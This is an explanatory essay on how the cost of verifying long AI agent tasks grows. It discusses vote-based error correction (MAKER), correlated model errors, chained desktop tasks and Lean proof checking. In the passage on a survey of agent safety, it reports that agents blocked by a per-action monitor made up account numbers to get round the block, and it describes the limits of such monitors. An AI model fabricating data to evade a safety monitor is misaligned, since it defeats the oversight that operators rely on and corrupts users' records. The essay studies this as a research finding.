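# Whether checking long AI tasks can be split into locally checkable steps

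## Local checks, global properties and how cost can grow

When an AI system finishes work that would take a person days or weeks, someone has to check whether the result is right. One proposal is to divide the work into small pieces and check each one separately, so that the effort of checking grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Whether that is possible is an old question in software engineering and logic, where people have long built things too large to inspect in one sitting. It has become pressing for AI agents, which carry out many actions in a row with little supervision, because the tasks they can finish are getting longer so quickly.

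METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, tracks this growth with what it calls the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the hours a human expert would need, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that pace held for another year, horizons would grow roughly tenfold, from 27 hours to 270, or close to seven working weeks.

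The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a horizon of 27 hours, that means a range of about 12 to 62 hours. A 50% horizon also means that half the attempts at tasks of that length fail. METR can tell which attempts failed because it chose tasks with checkable answers, but someone who gives an agent a week of real work usually has no answer key.

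Reading everything the agent produced is the obvious fallback, but people are already giving it up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that aimed to double its output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review filled the gap. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up, but this measure is coarse and misses defects that nobody has noticed yet.

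Having another AI review the code has not obviously solved the problem either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the trouble of handling a large volume of changes. These results are correlations, though, and the interviews suggest that teams already swamped with changes are the ones that turn to AI review. People inside AI companies are also reading less code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They argue that the volume of AI output threatens to defeat human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to follow. If they are right, the problem is quantity, and dividing the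 work is the natural thing to try.

### An online shop, taken apart

An online shop might have a basket that adds up what the customer has chosen, a payment module that charges the card, a stock module that tracks what is in the warehouse, and a mailer that sends the receipt. Each of these is a *part*, a piece small enough for someone to do and check separately. In a task that unfolds over time, such a piece is called a *step*. A *specification* states what a part or a whole system must do. The basket's specification might be that the total equals the sum of the prices, less any discount. A *local check* looks at one part, including what it receives and hands on, and ignores the rest of the work. Putting three items in the basket and comparing its total with a sum done by hand is a local check.

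Suppose the basket sends its total in euros but the payment module expects cents. A customer who owes 40 euros then pays 40 cents. Each module passes its own check, because the basket adds correctly and the payment module charges the number it receives. This is an *integration error*, a fault that appears only when the parts are combined.

The remedy is a *contract* that specifies the interface between parts by stating what a part may assume and what it must guarantee in return. Here the payment module may assume that it receives a whole number of cents, and must guarantee to charge that amount exactly once. With this contract, a local check of the basket catches the fault, because the basket is now required to pass on the amount in cents.

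*Interface* here means everything through which one part can affect another. This includes the number that passes from the basket to the payment module, but also channels that nobody designed. If the stock and payment modules share a database, a nightly stock count that ties up the database for a minute will also stop payments for a minute. A description of the messages between the two modules would not include this dependency.

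A *global property* belongs to the whole result and may not be visible in any one part. Speed is an easy example. If the checkout runs through ten parts in sequence, each with a limit of half a second, every part can pass by taking 0.4 seconds while the customer waits four seconds. Security is a harder example. Whether a customer can ever see another customer's address depends on every route an address can take, including the mailer and a forgotten log file.

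Some global properties follow from local checks, usually through an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. In the shop, the units on the shelf plus the units sold should equal the units received from suppliers. A delivery adds the same number to the shelf and to the units received. A sale moves one unit from the shelf to the units sold. If the condition is true on opening day and these are the only two operations, it is still true after a million sales, and no one needs to check each sale. *Compositional verification* similarly proves that an entire system is correct from separate proofs about its parts.

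*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, treats an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and a safety property as a condition on the whole sequence, for example that the agent authenticates a user before it opens that user's data. In one experiment it describes, a monitor inspected each action before the agent could carry it out and stopped up to 94% of the forbidden ones. In most settings, the agents still finished fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely. When the monitor blocked one route, they made up account numbers to get round it, then got stuck in a loop of making up more. Dantas and colleagues give this evidence their lowest certainty rating because the experiment used only two open-weight models and nobody has replicated its figures. It still illustrates how agents can have a high pass rate on single actions and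 a very low one on whole tasks.

Software engineers sort their tests by how much of the system each one covers. A *unit test* runs one part by itself, such as the basket with its three items. An *integration test* checks that two or more parts work together, and would reveal the mismatch between euros and cents. A *system test* runs the complete shop, from the first click to the receipt, and checks it against the specification for the whole system.

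### A simple model of the cost

The cost of checking a divided task has three terms:

total cost = checks of the parts + checks of the interfaces + checks of the whole

Suppose checking a part takes 1 unit of work and checking an interface takes 0.1. These figures are invented, and they leave out the check of the whole for now. If every pair of parts can interact, *n* parts have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 interfaces. Ten parts have 45 interfaces, so checking takes 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 units. A hundred parts have 4,950, so checking takes 100 + 495 = 595 units. A task with ten times as many parts therefore takes about 41 times as much work to check.

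If each part touches only three others, *n* parts have 3*n*/2 interfaces, because each part has three and two parts share each one. Ten parts then have 15 interfaces and take 11.5 units to check, and a hundred parts have 150 interfaces and take 115 units.

| Parts | Interfaces, every pair interacts | Total cost | Interfaces, three neighbours each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 14.5 | 15 | 11.5 |
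| 100 | 4,950 | 595 | 150 | 115 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 50,950 | 1,500 | 1,150 |

If each part has three neighbours, the cost is *linear*, meaning that it doubles when the task doubles. If every pair of parts interacts, it is *superlinear*, meaning that it more than doubles. Going from 100 parts to 200 then raises the cost from 595 units to 2,190, a factor of nearly 3.7, and for larger tasks the factor approaches four. Cost that quadruples when the task doubles is *quadratic*.

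At ten parts the two arrangements are hard to tell apart, so experience with small projects is little help in predicting which one a large project will resemble. When every pair interacts, checking the interfaces takes as much work as checking the parts at 21 parts, and more beyond that. Reducing the work per interface to 0.01 units delays that point to 201 parts. In the other arrangement, even if an interface takes a full unit of work, as much as a part, the total is 2.5 units per part and still grows linearly. The work per interface therefore affects the size of the total, but how the total grows depends on the number of interfaces.

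Two simplifications make the result look better than it is. The model counts only pairs of parts, but some faults arise only when three parts combine, and a hundred parts contain 161,700 possible trios. The model also leaves out the check of the whole, which can range from trivial to infeasible. A monitor that applies fixed rules to each of an agent's actions does a constant amount of work per action, so its total work grows linearly with the length of the plan, but it cannot take account of actions the agent has not yet chosen. Model checking, which explores every state a system could reach, can cover the whole plan. However, Dantas and colleagues report that the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and that the systems researchers have verified this way handle between 5 and 30 actions.

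### Finding, running and reading

People who disagree about how much work checking takes are often counting different parts of it. A person or program has to find a proof or test that would expose the fault, a machine has to run it, and a person has to read the specification and the results to see whether they match what was wanted.

Suppose the shop charges a customer twice when she clicks the payment button twice on a slow connection. An engineer might take an afternoon to think of that case and write a test for it. Running the test takes a second, so a machine can repeat it after every later change. A person still has to read one line, that two clicks must produce one charge, and agree that this is what the shop wants. For a rule about refunds across three currencies, that reading could easily take longer than all the other steps.

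These costs need not grow together, and AI affects them unequally. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of automating a task as falling exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while human time and experience set a floor under the cost of verifying it. The model is theoretical, but it fits the pattern at the company that He and colleagues studied, where machine review expanded and human review declined. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, a summary of the model for managers, reports the economists' warning that using AI to check AI, as a way around this floor, can reinforce errors when the two systems share the same assumptions.

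Reading the specification is the hardest of these tasks to delegate. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models translated plain-English planning problems into a formal language. About 96% of the translations were grammatical, but only 25% to 34% had the same meaning as the English. Given a wrong translation, even a checker that runs perfectly will certify the wrong thing, using very little machine time. These figures come from a single benchmark and may well be out of date for current models, but whatever the share of wrong translations, a grammar checker will not reveal which ones they are.

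The model above applies separately to each resource that checking uses, with different amounts for each. An interface that a machine can test with a tenth of the compute needed to test a part may take a person longer to understand than the parts on either side of it.

### Three views of how the cost grows

On the first view, a task with twice as many steps needs about twice as much checking, as long as the steps are small enough and something, such as a vote among several AI runs, catches the errors at each step before the next begins.

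On the second view, the effort of checking grows faster than the task because each new part has to fit with the existing ones. Supporters can cite machine-checked software proofs whose length grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement each one proved.

On the third view, neither rule holds in general, because the effort of checking depends on how the parts of a task connect. It grows roughly linearly when the parts have few interfaces and clear contracts, and closer to quadratically when many parts can affect one another, openly or through hidden channels.

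## The case for near-linear cost: correcting errors at every step

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without an error in about 37% of attempts, and a thousand steps in about one attempt in 23,000. This assumes that a single mistake ruins the result and that nobody corrects mistakes along the way. People who expect the work of checking to grow almost linearly with the number of steps reject the second assumption. Correcting each mistake before the next step begins keeps errors from building up.

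Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER on this principle and ran it for more than a million steps. For each step, MAKER calls a language model with the instructions and the current state of the work, but not the history of earlier steps. It repeats the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, counting two answers as the same only if they match exactly. Before counting, it discards answers that are too long or break the required format, because such answers often contain other errors too. The winning answer contains an action and the resulting state, and MAKER passes that state to the next step.

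A task divided this way is a chain in which each step connects only to the steps before and after it, so the number of interfaces grows linearly with the number of steps. MAKER's vote covers the interface along with the step, because the answer being voted on includes the state passed to the next step.

### How the votes add up

Let *p* be the chance that a single vote is right, and suppose that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. (This is the worst case, because wrong votes that scatter over several answers are less likely to win.) Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The result is a series that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This is true of every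 such pair, so it also gives the overall odds:

odds that the right answer wins a step = (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ

At 99% accuracy, the odds that a single vote is correct are 99 to 1. A lead of two votes raises the odds to 9,801 to 1, and a lead of four raises them to about 96 million to 1.

The whole task succeeds only if every step does. Writing *r* for (1 − *p*)/*p*, the probability of completing *s* steps without an error is

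P(success) = 1/(1 + *r*ᵏ)ˢ

For a long task, this is very close to *e* raised to the power −*s* × *r*ᵏ. To reach a target probability *t*, MAKER therefore needs a lead of at least

*k* = ln(*s*/ln(1/*t*)) / ln(1/*r*)

rounded up to a whole number. If the accuracy and the target stay fixed, only *s* varies, so the required lead grows as the logarithm of the number of steps.

Each vote moves the right answer's lead up by one with probability *p* and down by one with probability 1 − *p*, an average gain of 2*p* − 1. Reaching a lead of *k* therefore takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes, and the whole task takes about

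*s* × *k*/(2*p* − 1) calls

Since *k* grows as ln *s*, the cost grows as *s* ln *s*.

Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time and the whole task should succeed 90% of the time. For a thousand steps, the formula for *k* gives 1.99, which rounds up to 2, and the task takes about 2,040 calls. For a million steps, it gives 3.50, which rounds up to 4, and the task takes about 4.08 million calls. A task a thousand times as long therefore takes about two thousand times as many calls.

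*s* ln *s* grows slightly faster than linearly. Going from one million steps to two million raises the required lead from 3.50 to 3.65, but both round up to 4, so the cost exactly doubles. The accuracy of each vote affects the required lead much more than the number of steps does. A million steps need a lead of 8 and about 10 votes per step when votes are right 90% of the time, but a lead of 40 and about 200 votes per step when they are right 60% of the time.

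The calculation changes if each call handles many steps. Two calls then agree only if they match on every step, and a call covering *m* steps is entirely right with probability *p*ᵐ. At 99% accuracy, that is about one call in 23,000 when *m* is a thousand. Almost every call produces its own unique mixture of right and wrong steps, and MAKER has to keep paying for calls until some of them match. The formulas of Meyerson and colleagues give the following costs for a million steps, again with 99% accuracy and a 90% target:

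| Steps per call | Lead needed | Cost, in millions of single-step answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 3 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 46,800 |

Handling ten steps per call takes slightly less computation than handling one, because there are fewer votes to win. The argument therefore requires only that each call handle few enough steps for whole answers to match often, not that it handle as few as possible. The table also favors large batches by assuming that accuracy per step stays at 99% however many steps a call handles.

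### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost never with more.

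Each call contained the previous move, the current arrangement of the disks and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if it had not just moved, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. The model was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning before answering. Meyerson and colleagues chose it because it had the lowest projected cost of the commercial models they tried. They estimated its accuracy on a sample of steps and calculated that a lead of three would give a 95% chance of a perfect run. MAKER discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

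MAKER solved the puzzle without an error. The vast majority of steps needed only the first three rounds of voting, and the number still undecided fell exponentially after that. In earlier trials, accuracy per step had also stayed stable as the number of disks increased. The formulas depend on this stability because they hold *p* constant as the task grows.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds. The third peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top, and the right move was to take disk 2 off. Some answers wrongly treated disk 14 as the top of the stack and put disk 13 on the peg, which is illegal because disk 2 is smaller. These answers put disk 13 in different positions in the list describing the new stack. Because MAKER counts only exact matches, the votes for this illegal move were split between two candidates, and the right answer eventually pulled ahead.

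A few lines of code that applied the game's rules would have rejected both wrong candidates immediately. MAKER's format filter already checked that every arrangement included each of the 20 disks exactly once. This condition is an invariant because every legal move preserves it, but both wrong arrangements also satisfied it.

### What the formulas take for granted

Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The steps and the strategy came with the task, so the experiment tested only whether a model can carry out a given plan. The fixed strategy also supplied the right answer to every step, which let Meyerson and colleagues measure accuracy and choose *k* in advance. Most real work doesn't come with these answers. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model propose its own ways of dividing up long multiplications and vote on those as well. With enough votes, it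 solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. That is encouraging, but there is already a known way to break multiplication into steps.

The state that passes from step to step must also be complete. In Towers of Hanoi, the arrangement of the disks and the last move contain everything the next call needs. Most work produces more information than a short description can hold, such as the reason an engineer rejected an obvious design. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compare the loss from passing on a summary with the loss from having one agent work with an ever longer history. They measured both on a ledger-reconciliation task and predicted that splitting the work among agents that each handle five steps would succeed more often than using one agent on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 steps. It did, and the success rate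 was within 9 percentage points of their prediction each time.

That result favours dividing the work, but with a million handoffs, each one must be extremely reliable. Even if each handoff had only a one-in-a-million chance of losing something essential, a million-step task would fail about 63% of the time. Voting would not help, because every voter on the next step would receive the same incomplete state.

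The right answer must also be more likely than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer on a step 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right answer only 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of four lowers that to 16%, so more voting makes the result worse. Such steps can be hard to detect from average accuracy. If one step in 10,000 is like this, average accuracy falls by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but a million-step task contains about a hundred of them and has practically no chance of success.

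More fundamentally, a vote measures only agreement, so it can accept an answer that doesn't meet its specification. If every run of a model overlooked that the online shop's payment module expects cents, the runs would all agree on the wrong amount. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which develops a theory of networks with sound local checks, classes MAKER's voting as "stochastic redundancy" (repeated random attempts) rather than a deterministic check.

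### Do mistakes come independently?

The formulas assume that votes are independent and that each has the same chance of being right. In an early trial, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. That rules out heavy overlap between the errors in the two runs, but a sample of that size could easily miss a problem that affects one step in 100,000.

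The full run had enough steps to reveal such problems. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been one or two at most. They found far more when they allowed long answers and repaired faulty formatting. Discarding long or badly formatted answers removed some of the overlap. This was the filter's main benefit, since filtering barely changed average accuracy. Errors were therefore not independent even on a puzzle with uniform steps and an explicit strategy, but requiring a three-vote lead was still enough to correct them.

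Mistakes can also spread from one step to the next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half its attempts. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models stayed more accurate over a long history, but a history full of mistakes still made them less accurate.

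Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. For the other models, removing old turns from the history helped a great deal. Telling models to check their earlier work had mixed results, and taking a majority vote on each turn while keeping the history helped only slightly. This suggests that much of MAKER's success comes from starting every step afresh, and not only from voting. Sinha and colleagues could safely drop old turns only because the running total contained everything that mattered about them, so the method would struggle on tasks where no such summary is available.

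The evidence for correlated errors in more realistic work is weaker than it looks. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take at least two hours. They argue that this decline is faster than independent errors would produce, and conclude that an agent that makes one mistake tends to make more. But they did not measure correlation between steps. They predicted the success rate on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours by raising the success rate on short tasks to the fourth power, and eight of the ten models beat that prediction. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, for example, was predicted to succeed about 30% of the time and succeeded 63% of the time.

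With a fixed error rate per step, correlation between steps makes a long task less likely to fail, although Khanal and colleagues also argue that it makes failure exponentially more likely. Two steps that each fail 10% of the time both succeed 81% of the time if their failures are independent, and 90% of the time if they always fail together, because the same number of errors then spoils fewer attempts at the task. Sinha and colleagues found that a mistake raises the error rate of later steps, which does make long tasks more likely to fail. MAKER's votes become less reliable for a different reason, when several attempts at the same step go wrong in the same way.

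### Chains of individually checked tasks

In *ChainWorld*, Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compare success on parts with success on the whole more directly. They joined desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, such as editing a spreadsheet, into 347 chains of two to four tasks and gave them to four AI agents. Each task comes with a program that checks the result. In one version of the test, the agent received the tasks one at a time, and the checker ran after each.

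If tasks in a chain fail independently, an agent that passes 63% of them should complete 40% of chains of two, 25% of chains of three and 16% of chains of four. Weighting these figures by the number of chains of each length gives the predictions in this table:

| Model | Tasks passed | Chains completed, predicted | Chains completed, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 63% | 26% | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | 50% | 14% | 17% |
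| Kimi 2.5 | 41% | 9% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 2% | 2% |

The observed rates all match or slightly exceed the predictions, and the gaps are within the margins of error that Siu and colleagues report. Most chains failed, but no more often than the pass rates of their tasks imply. This supports the near-linear view, because it suggests that making each task more reliable would make the whole chain more reliable.

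The comparison uses pass rates inside the chains, though, and being part of a chain may itself make a task harder. When GPT 5.5 received all the tasks of a chain at once, it passed only 49% of them and completed 15% of the chains. Siu and colleagues give GPT 5.5's published score on single OSWorld tasks for context, but they warn that it does not cover a matching set of tasks, so it cannot be used to measure how much harder chaining makes them.

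The chains also contain fewer harmful interactions between tasks than ordinary work does. Siu and colleagues excluded pairs in which, for example, the first task shut down a program that the second needed. When tasks arrived one at a time, the agent could damage earlier work after the checker had approved it, so a chain could count as complete even if the desktop no longer passed every check at the end.

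Agents in ChainWorld could not retry a failed task. With three attempts at each task, and an independent 63% chance of passing on each attempt, they would have passed 95% of tasks and completed 81% of chains of four. These estimates are optimistic because an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. Still, the most common problem in a sample of 320 failed runs, at 60%, was that the agent produced the right kind of file with a wrong value or format. A local check can catch such errors if someone has specified the right value.

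### Checkers with the same blind spots

When no such specification exists, the natural substitute is one or more other AI models, but models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. Multiple choice exaggerates the overlap somewhat because it offers only a few wrong answers.

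Repeated runs of a single model, as in MAKER, can overlap even more. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), researchers had models predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of the people, and five runs were no more accurate than one. Using models from different developers helps only to a degree. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured correlations of roughly 0.24 to 0.85 between models of different families. At those correlations, if each model is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of infinitely many models would still have between 21% and 90% of a single model's error rate.

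*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for this limit. If the votes of *n* models have a correlation of γ, their average varies as much as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.25, a hundred models are worth about 3.9 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than four. A large enough correlated vote still finds the right answer, though more slowly, if what the models share only adds noise and never makes a wrong answer the most popular one. The failures come from questions that most of the models get wrong together.

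*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well language models grade the individual steps of agents that use tools. The models often missed factual errors and broken rules when these were small or buried in long texts. This is a reason to give an AI judge short pieces to check, although doing so doesn't help it catch mistakes that it would have made itself.

Shared mistakes limit MAKER's formulas in a way that a larger *k* cannot fix. Suppose that on one step in 100,000, every run of the model prefers the same wrong answer. A million-step task then contains about ten such steps and will almost certainly fail, however many votes MAKER takes. For a 90% chance of success, no more than about one step in ten million can have a shared mistake, or one in a hundred million if the task is ten times as long. The tolerable rate of shared mistakes is therefore inversely proportional to the task's length,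 even though the number of votes per step grows only logarithmically.

Getting below that rate requires a check that does not rely on the models. A short program can decide whether a move in Towers of Hanoi is right, and a proof checker can do the same for a line of formal mathematics. Where such a program exists, voting is unnecessary because one correct answer is enough. Voting is most useful for steps that no program can judge, but some of those steps have no single right answer for the votes to converge on.

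## The case for near-linear cost: proofs and computations that can be checked line by line

A proof checker rejects a wrong line of formal mathematics no matter how many AI models vote for it. In a formal proof, every line is either an axiom, which the system takes as given, or follows from earlier lines by one of a short list of rules. Suppose line 12 is "*n* is even" and line 30 is "if *n* is even, then *n*² is even". One of the rules then allows line 31, "*n*² is even". A program needs no information about even numbers to check line 31. It only has to compare symbols to confirm that line 30 has the form "if A, then B", that line 12 matches A, and that line 31 matches B.

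In a formal proof, the invariant is that every line is true. If the axioms are true and each rule leads only from true lines to true lines, the last line is true, however long the proof is. This makes formal proof the clearest example of a long task that local checks cover completely.

Proofs also avoid the growth in interfaces that makes checking quadratic. Any line may depend on any earlier one, so the number of possible connections grows with the square of the length, but each line cites the ones it uses, and the checker looks only at those. A later line can use an earlier theorem only through its statement, not the details of its proof, so the statement is a complete contract. A proof has no equivalent of the hidden database that the online shop's modules shared. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, compares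 a mathematician using it to a program manager who sets a project's architecture while people around the world, many of them strangers to each other, fill in the holes.

### Checking millions of small pieces

Lean separates writing a proof from checking it. Large, complicated programs, including language models, can help write the proof, and nobody has to trust them because a small program called the *kernel* checks the result. *Lecture 14* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of MIT course notes, presents this separation as the reason Lean suits AI-generated mathematics. One person can read an independent version of the kernel, which has about 6,000 to 8,000 lines of code by Floris van Doorn's estimate on a forum for Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

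Lean stores a proof as a nested expression instead of numbered lines, but its kernel still checks the proof piece by piece. It determines what each piece proves and, where necessary, whether two expressions are equal by definition. By a user's rough count in the Zulip Chat Archive (2019), checking mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, took 44.3 million operations of the first kind and 4.7 million of the second. Mathlib has grown a great deal since.

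The Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark, measures how long different checkers take on the same proof files. The table compares the official kernel with nano-lean, the fastest checker in the current round. The nano-lean times for the first three files are approximate because they come from rounded ratios.

| Proof file | Size | Official kernel | Per 100 MB | nano-lean | Per 100 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
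| Lean's core library | 332 MB | 67 s | 20 s | 3.9 s | 1.2 s |
| Lean's standard library | 557 MB | 111 s | 20 s | 6.2 s | 1.1 s |
| Navier–Stokes and Euler proofs | 1.5 GB | 672 s | 45 s | 16 s | 1.1 s |
| mathlib | 5.9 GB | 2,022 s | 34 s | 63 s | 1.1 s |

Checking time with nano-lean is almost exactly proportional to file size. The official kernel scales somewhat worse, since mathlib is 18 times the size of the core library but takes 30 times as long to check. Nano-lean checks the same files without this slowdown, so the cause is probably the official kernel's design rather than anything inherent in large proofs. Four files are a small sample, but they cover very different material.

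Some short proofs take a long time to check. Lean allows a step to assert that two expressions are equal because calculating them gives the same value, and the kernel then has to do the calculation. The step may be short even if the calculation takes a trillion operations. One of the Arena's stress tests of this kind, a 111-kilobyte file, takes the official kernel 14 seconds, roughly 600 times as long per byte as the core library. nano-lean finishes the same file in about a millisecond, so a better checker can avoid some of these calculations, but no checker can avoid all of them. The linear rule therefore holds only if "length" includes the calculations that a proof leaves to the kernel.

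### When the kernel is wrong

Every check relies on the kernel, but the work of making the kernel trustworthy does not grow with the length of any proof. That work does have to continue after the kernel is in use. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's official kernel accepted it, although it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check certain arguments in a definition, which allowed the proof to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after the bug was reported to them.

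The usual protection is a second kernel, which *Lean4Lean* (2024) argues for and provides. The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel, but only in a version that was a week out of date and had a different bug, so the proof had to exploit both bugs at once. The Lean4Lean kernel had the same bug as the official one because that part of its code was translated from the official code. Kernels can therefore share flaws, as language models can, but programmers can find out where a kernel's code came from and fix a bug permanently. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped search the official kernel for more bugs using an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and nanoda caught every one the search found. The official kernel now rejects all 97 invalid proofs in the Arena's tests.

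### A proof from 10,000 agents

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem shows how much work people can leave unchecked when a kernel checks the proof. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even when the motion starts smoothly. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, 88 hours after the first agents started. While solving the problem, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Reading that much text at 250 words a minute would take a person more than 700 years without a break.

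Nobody has to read the record of the search, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The official kernel can recheck the file of Navier–Stokes and Euler proofs in 11 minutes, and nano-lean can do so in 16 seconds. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The time needed for checking thus depends on the length of the finished proof and not on the length of the search, though someone still has to do the search and the formalisation.

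In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. An average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, over a sign error. Three cases are weak evidence, but Lean's kernel is very good at catching sign errors.

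### What "checked in Lean" leaves to people

The Xena Project, a blog about using Lean for mathematics, sets out four questions to ask before accepting that a machine has checked a theorem. *The Footprint Moved*, from Artificial Wasteland, a website that publishes machine-checked results, sums them up: does the code state what its authors say it does, does it compile, does it use only the stated axioms, and does a second kernel accept it? The site checked its own 26 Lean files against these questions. Six kernels accepted all 26, but half of the site's descriptions of them, 13 in all, overstated what the files proved.

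Machines can largely answer every question except the first. An example from the Xena Project shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless in one respect, since Lean's kernel would reject any proof of the false statement.

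A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately put one into a statement of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis replaced the exact equation with a condition based on this subtraction, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels accepted the proof. He then tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 was the right sum only for 6.

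OpenAI's release contains a milder form of the same gap. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the Xena Project found about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. In December 2026 it posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers make the stronger claim that there are infinitely many such spaces.

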